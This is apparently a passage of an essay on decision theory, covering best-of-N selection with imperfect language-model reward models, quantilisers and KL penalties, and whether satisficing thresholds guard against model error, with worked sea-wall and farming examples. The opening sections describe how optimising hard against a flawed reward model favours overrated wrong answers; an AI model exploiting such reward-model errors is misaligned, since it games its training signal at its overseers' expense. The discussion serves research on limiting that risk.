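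A reward model that only passes or fails answers can't favour the overrated ones in this way. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula for this case, in which best-of-$N$ accuracy levels off at the proportion of passing answers that are correct. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model ranks every answer correctly, maximising its score is the best way to select among the $N$ answers.

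Even then, limiting $N$ lowers the quality of the best answer fairly little. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that if answer quality follows a normal distribution, the best of $N$ answers is on average at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises the expected best from about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean to about 3.9.

Developers can also train a language model to produce high-scoring answers directly. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. This penalty is a weaker safeguard than a quantiliser, which limits how much the probability of each answer can rise. Suppose training raises the probability of an overrated answer from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The divergence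 is only about 0.013. A quantiliser with $q$ at 1% can have a divergence of up to 4.6, but it could raise that answer's probability to one in ten million at most. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence while being no more useful than the original.

They also examined two reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but light tails alone don't make maximising safe, because the errors may depend on whether an answer is good.

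*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) provides evidence of this dependence. The researchers used mathematics and programming questions with checkable answers, and an existing set of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 question and language model pairs. Six reward models scored the answers. To measure accuracy at each $N$, the researchers drew $N$ of the 10,000 answers, selected the highest-scoring one, and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

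Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. The average matters most when $N$ is small and the spread when $N$ is large. If scores are normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $N$ is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Using the subscripts $c$ for correct and $w$ for wrong answers, and setting the two maximums equal, gives the approximate point at which wrong answers catch up:

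$$N^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If correct answers score 1.5 points higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, $N^*$ is about 90. Beyond roughly that point, more selection lowers accuracy, eventually to near zero. In the real data, accuracy rose and then fell in some settings, and kept rising or levelled off in others. Poor training data can make the decline start much earlier. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% label noise, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree, made best-of-$N$ worse once $N$ exceeded 16.

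Yano and colleagues then tested a rule that limits the search without information about which answers are correct. After at least 32 answers, the rule fits two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the other distribution has the larger spread and the estimated $N^*$ is no greater than the number of answers so far, the rule stops the search and returns the highest-scoring answer. They reported results for the reward model with which over-selection was most common. On questions where more selection eventually reduced accuracy, stopping early was more accurate than using the full budget and required far fewer answers. It did not improve accuracy on questions where accuracy kept rising with more selection.

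The stopping rule depends heavily on its estimates. In the example above, $N^*$ would be about 270,000 if the standard deviation for wrong answers were 1.3, and about 10 if it were 1.7. An estimate of 1.5 based on 32 wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.19, which is too large to distinguish these cases reliably. The rule also fails if wrong answers have the higher average score, because it would then treat them as the correct ones. Yano and colleagues found that this was rare with their reward models.

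## Whether a maximiser with a better model makes thresholds unnecessary

The farmer who shrank her estimates correctly nearly always found a good seed variety, while the satisficer found one only 76% of the time. When the boat seller included their uncertainty about the highest offer in the calculation, the best threshold fell without any separate rule about settling for less. Results like these suggest a general objection to using thresholds as protection against model error.

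1. Model error is uncertainty about the environment.
2. A decision maker can put any uncertainty into the model by listing the possible environments and giving each a probability.
3. A maximiser who uses this fuller model does at least as well in expectation as anyone using another rule.
4. Thresholds therefore add nothing.

Suppose a coastal town is preparing for sea level rise. The table shows what each policy would be worth in millions of pounds.

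| Policy | Small rise | Moderate rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Low wall | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| High wall | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A council that planned only for a small rise would build nothing. If it also considers the other two possible rises and gives the three probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the low wall has the highest expected value, at 65, so the council can correct its mistake without a threshold.

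### Errors that nobody has listed

The council can give a probability only to something it has thought of. It may not have considered, for example, that a wall could trap rainwater behind it and flood the town from the other side. Philosophers and economists call this "unawareness". Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe a scale of uncertainty that runs from risks that statistics can describe adequately to cases where people don't know that they are ignorant. The objection is most convincing at the statistical end of this scale.

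The council could reserve 10% for "something else", but it would then have to estimate how much each policy is worth in that case. The low wall's lead over no wall is only 3, so the choice would change if no wall were worth over 27 more than the low wall when "something else" happened. Nobody can estimate that difference without knowing what "something else" is.

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) separates doubt about which of several models is right from the fear that they are all wrong. Its criterion gives option $a$ the score

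$$\min_{p}\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(a)] + \min_{q \in Q} c(p,q)\right\},$$

where $u$ is utility, $Q$ is the set of models the decision maker has proposed, and $c(p,q)$ is a penalty that grows as the distribution $p$ moves away from model $q$. Every distribution counts, but one far from all the proposed models has to be very bad to affect the score.

This rule uses no threshold, so fear of unlisted errors isn't in itself a reason to satisfice. A satisficer who has never thought of trapped rainwater is no better prepared for it than a maximiser who hasn't either. Mogensen and Thorstad mention the idea that options that are satisfactory in many known scenarios are also more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones, but they aren't sure they would endorse it.

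### When the prior decides the answer

Even if the list of environments is complete, the council needs a prior, and each of the three policies is best under some prior.

| Small rise | Moderate rise | Large rise | Best policy | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | No wall | 72 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | Low wall | 65 |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | High wall | 50 |

Moving ten percentage points of probability from a small rise to a large one changes the decision. The philosopher John Broome, whose view Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, recommends making the best guess one can and maximising anyway. In his favour, small errors in the prior do little harm here. Under the first prior the low wall is worth 71, so a council that chose it by mistake would lose only 1.

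Large errors in the prior can greatly reduce expected value. If the council builds nothing because it relies on the first prior when the third is correct, its expected value is 28 instead of 50. Mogensen and Thorstad say the main worry behind robust approaches is that the best policy under a best guess can be catastrophic under other probabilities that the evidence also allows. A shop that resets its prices every week can discover that its prior was poor, but the town may build only once.

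### Better in the model and better in the environment

The maximiser does at least as well "in expectation" when the expectation uses its own probabilities, but it can do worse in the actual environment. The boat seller who considered only 0.8 and 1 as possible highest offers, and learned correctly from every offer, never sold the boat when the highest offer was really 0.6.

Manski (2020), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, uses the term "as-if optimisation" for estimating a model and then choosing what would be optimal if the estimates were accurate. He argues that we should judge such a rule by its results in every state of the world the decision maker considers possible, not only those the model includes. One of his examples is choosing the medical treatment with the best average result in the data. This rule is well grounded when the data come from an ideal randomised trial. With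 other data, it can choose badly because the patients who received a treatment may have differed from those who didn't.

A weaker version of the claim is true. Suppose the council gives every listed environment a positive probability and picks the policy with the highest average result under those probabilities. A threshold rule can then do better than this policy in one listed environment only if it does worse in another, because otherwise its average would be higher.

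Wald, the statistician behind maximin, proved a rough converse in the 1940s. Under fairly general conditions, if nobody can improve on a rule in this way, a maximiser would follow that rule, or one close to it, under some prior. A maximiser could therefore have chosen any good threshold rule, but the council would still have to find the right prior, and Wald's result doesn't supply it.

### Minimax regret

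Maximin, the best-worst-case rule, needs no prior. Neither does minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest shortfall against the best available choice is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_s \left[\max_b w(b,s) - w(a,s)\right],$$

where $w(a,s)$ is the value of policy $a$ in environment $s$. Applied to the town, the two rules disagree.

| Policy | Regret, small rise | Regret, moderate rise | Regret, large rise | Largest regret | Lowest value |
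|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Low wall | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| High wall | 50 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Minimax regret selects the low wall and maximin selects the high one. A council that instead wanted a satisfactory result in as many environments as possible would first have to decide what level counts as satisfactory. It would build the high wall if it required 50, the low wall if it required 60, and nothing if it required 90. Minimax regret doesn't require a satisfactory level to be set, and it is less pessimistic than maximin.

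The weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the council also considers moving the town inland, which is worth 10 after a small or moderate rise and 90 after a large one. The largest regrets become 90 for no wall, 70 for the low wall, 50 for the high wall and 90 for moving. Minimax regret now selects the high wall, although nothing about either wall has changed. A council that counts the environments in which a policy reaches a threshold of either 50 or 60 would make the same choice as before.

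### The cost of the better model

The objection also treats calculation as free. An obvious repair is to subtract the cost. If $U(\pi)$ is the value of plan $\pi$ and $C(\pi)$ is the cost of evaluating it, the decision maker should maximise

$$U'(\pi) = U(\pi) - C(\pi).$$

But evaluating $U'$ also uses resources, as *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out, so the decision maker should subtract those as well, and so on without end. The extra calculation may also be hard. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003) proves that three basic versions of the problem of deciding how to deliberate are computationally hard, including the problem of dividing limited thinking time among several possible actions.

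Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, showed that the regress can continue beyond every finite level and still give a consistent model. The model represents how a person perceives all their options, including every way of refining those perceptions, and the person picks the option that seems best to them. Someone with limited abilities can therefore be coherently described as an optimiser, but the option they pick may still be a poor one. Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, uses the regress to question whether optimising is enough to make a choice rational.

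*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* takes the more practical approach of looking for the program that gives the best results on a particular machine, instead of the best amount of deliberation for each decision. A designer can do this once, in advance. The best program might well use a threshold, though the designer needs a model of the environments it will run in.

Everyone therefore has to stop deliberating at some point without proof that it was the best time to stop. That doesn't favour thresholds in particular, since a fixed time limit would also end the regress.

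In 2017 Manski used minimax regret to derive a threshold from the cost of deliberation. His decision maker knows the lowest and highest possible payoffs, $L$ and $U$, but no probabilities. They can take an arbitrary option at no cost, find the best one at cost $K$, or learn at cost $k$ whether any option reaches a threshold they choose. They can repeat this last step with a new threshold.

The best threshold is halfway between the bounds, because either answer then halves the range. Another check is worthwhile as long as it narrows the range by at least $k$, so the largest number of checks is

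$$M = \left\lfloor \log_2\frac{U-L}{k} \right\rfloor.$$

If payoffs are between 0 and 100 and each check reduces the payoff by 1, the decision maker should plan for up to six checks. Six checks reduce the payoff by 6 and leave a range of about 1.6, so the largest possible regret is about 7.6. Finding the best option is preferable only if doing so reduces the payoff by less than 7.6.

Here the better model contains a threshold, so it can't make thresholds unnecessary. But Manski takes $k$ and $K$ as given and deducts nothing for working out the plan, which is why CEIS Tor Vergata's *Testing Manski's Theory of Satisficing* calls his theory only a first step. *When and how to satisfice* (Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin, 2017) tested the theory on 48 people, who each faced 100 problems with payoffs between 1 and 100. The researchers generated the payoffs by a method designed to give people no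 basis for assigning probabilities. People's behaviour fitted the theory's account of how to satisfice better than its account of when to satisfice.

### Beating an uncertain target

A satisficer who aims to reach a target is a kind of maximiser. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995) showed in *Expected Utility without Utility* that maximising expected utility is the same as maximising the chance of reaching an uncertain target, so a maximiser is also a kind of satisficer.

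Let $U(x)$ be a utility function that never falls as the payoff $x$ rises, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It then has the mathematical properties of a cumulative probability, so we can imagine a random target $T$ for which $U(x)$ is the probability that $T$ is no higher than $x$. If $T$ is independent of the payoff $X$,

$$\mathbb{E}[U(X)] = \sum_x P(X=x)\,P(T \leq x) = P(X \geq T).$$

For example, a person whose utility rises linearly as the payoff goes from 0 to 200 behaves as if the target were equally likely to be anywhere in that range. A certain 100 meets the target half the time, and so does an even chance of 200 or nothing. If utility is instead $\sqrt{x/200}$, low targets are more likely. The certain 100 then meets the target 71% of the time and the gamble still 50%, so a person with this utility is risk-averse.

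Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved the same equivalence for Savage's theory, in which the probabilities are the decision maker's own. Nobody could tell from a person's choices whether they were maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target.

With a fixed target, the utility function is a single step. Someone who needs 100 prefers a 1% chance of 100 to a certain 99, and is indifferent between 99 and nothing. That makes sense if 99 is useless, but needs are rarely so exact, and a little uncertainty about the need reverses that preference. If the required amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 110, a certain 99 is enough 45% of the time, while the 1% chance of 100 succeeds only 0.5% of the time.

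The equivalence fails when the target and the payoff are linked. Suppose the farmer's rent is equally likely to be 100 or 150. One plan earns 100 when the rent is 100 and 150 when it is 150, so it always covers the rent. Another earns 150 when the rent is 100 and 100 when it is 150, so it covers the rent half the time. If utility depends only on income, both plans have the same expected utility. Bordley and LiCalzi give a similar example with investment returns and inflation, where a maximiser would need a different utility function for each state of the world.

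A satisficer with this objective has no special protection against model error, because the chance of reaching the target depends on the same estimated distribution of payoffs as expected utility does. The equivalence does not cover stopping rules or comparisons of options by how much error they tolerate.

Abbas and Matheson (2005), in *Normative target-based decision making*, introduced the "aspiration equivalent", a target that leads to the same choice between gambles as expected utility. An executive could give it to a manager as a goal. But somebody has to calculate the target from the utility function and the gambles, so the executive still needs a model.

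### Where the threshold comes from

A satisficer also needs some basis for the threshold. The next table compares three ways the farmer could set one, using her original four crops. The last column assumes that her model overestimates every crop's chance of success by 0.25.

| Basis | Threshold | Crops that qualify in the model | Crops whose real expected value reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need: the rent | 100 | All four | Maize |
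| Past results: her usual income | 120 | Maize, vegetables | None |
| Tolerated loss: 20% below the model's best | 144 | Maize, vegetables | None |

A threshold based on need doesn't depend on her crop estimates, so errors in them can't change it. It can still be wrong if she misjudges the need or the need changes. And it doesn't limit how much she gives up when her model is right, since barley also meets the threshold despite being worth 78 less than vegetables.

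Unlike need alone, past results show what was achievable. But a threshold based on them will be too high after a run of lucky years and out of date after the environment changes. Bordley and LiCalzi describe how such a target might drift. If uncertainty about the target has a standard deviation of 10 today, and the target's average moves each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5, the uncertainty will have a standard deviation of 20 in twelve years. If people lower their targets when their prospects are poor, as Simon expected, they may also accept a bad situation they could have escaped.

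A threshold set by tolerated loss has the opposite strengths to one set by need. At least one crop always qualifies in the model, and if the model is right, she can't lose more than 20% of the best expected value. But the threshold depends on the highest estimate, which is the one most likely to be too high. Here that estimate is so high that no crop really reaches the threshold.

So a satisficer still needs a model, but may need less of it to be right. The farmer has to know her rent to set a threshold by need, whereas she has to rank the crops correctly to choose well by maximising.

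### Robust satisficing for long-term policy

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing is a sound rule for policies whose effects last for decades or centuries. They focus on Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research organisation. Analysts simulate many possible futures and look for a policy that does reasonably well across a wide range of them, whereas info-gap theory works outwards from a single estimate.

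In a 2000 study, David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and both together. They built 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions, then varied the five assumptions that mattered most to the decision. The combined policy was preferable when it was at least moderately likely both that climate change would cause high damage and that the economy departed from standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale.

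Nobody can yet observe the long-run results of choosing policies by robust satisficing, so Mogensen and Thorstad judge the rule mainly by argument. They find it attractive that the rule takes account of many probability distributions. If policies are instead ranked by their lowest expected value, one extreme distribution determines a policy's rank, even if the policy does well under most moderate ones.

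However, calling a policy satisfactory under "more" distributions requires a way to measure how many there are, and this measure looks like a prior over distributions. Savage argued that anyone with such a prior can use it to average the distributions into one, which leads back to ordinary maximising. Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. If the evidence supports only an imprecise opinion, no single distribution in the set is the correct one, so a measure over the set doesn't give the probability that each is correct. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, partly because Lempert and his colleagues often write as if correct probabilities exist but are unknown.

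The reply is weaker still when analysts count futures instead of distributions, because exactly one future will happen. If the town's council counts the three rises equally, it in effect gives each a probability of one third. At a threshold of 60, the low wall succeeds in two of the three and moving inland in one. If the council divided "large rise" into three futures with the same values, moving inland would succeed in three of the five and the low wall in two.

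Mogensen and Thorstad then ask why a robust decision maker should satisfice instead of picking the policy that is best under the most distributions. They treat each distribution as a voter. Picking the policy that is most often best is like an election in which everyone has one vote. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a combination of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the council splits the combination into two similar versions, each might get 30%, and the tax would win. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, so the two versions needn't take votes from each other.

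This defence requires a fixed threshold, but Robust Decision Making usually defines a satisfactory result as one with small regret. Regret depends on the other options, as the town's regret did when the council considered moving inland. Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because decision makers don't want their choices to look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding spoiler effects matters much more. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it, so regret is the wrong measure of catastrophe.

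They draw no firm conclusion about whether policymakers should adopt the rule. They think its defenders may be able to answer the objections, but only by revising the usual version. In their view, the biggest remaining obstacle is that approval voting may be better than giving everyone one vote but still worse than some other voting method that uses no threshold.
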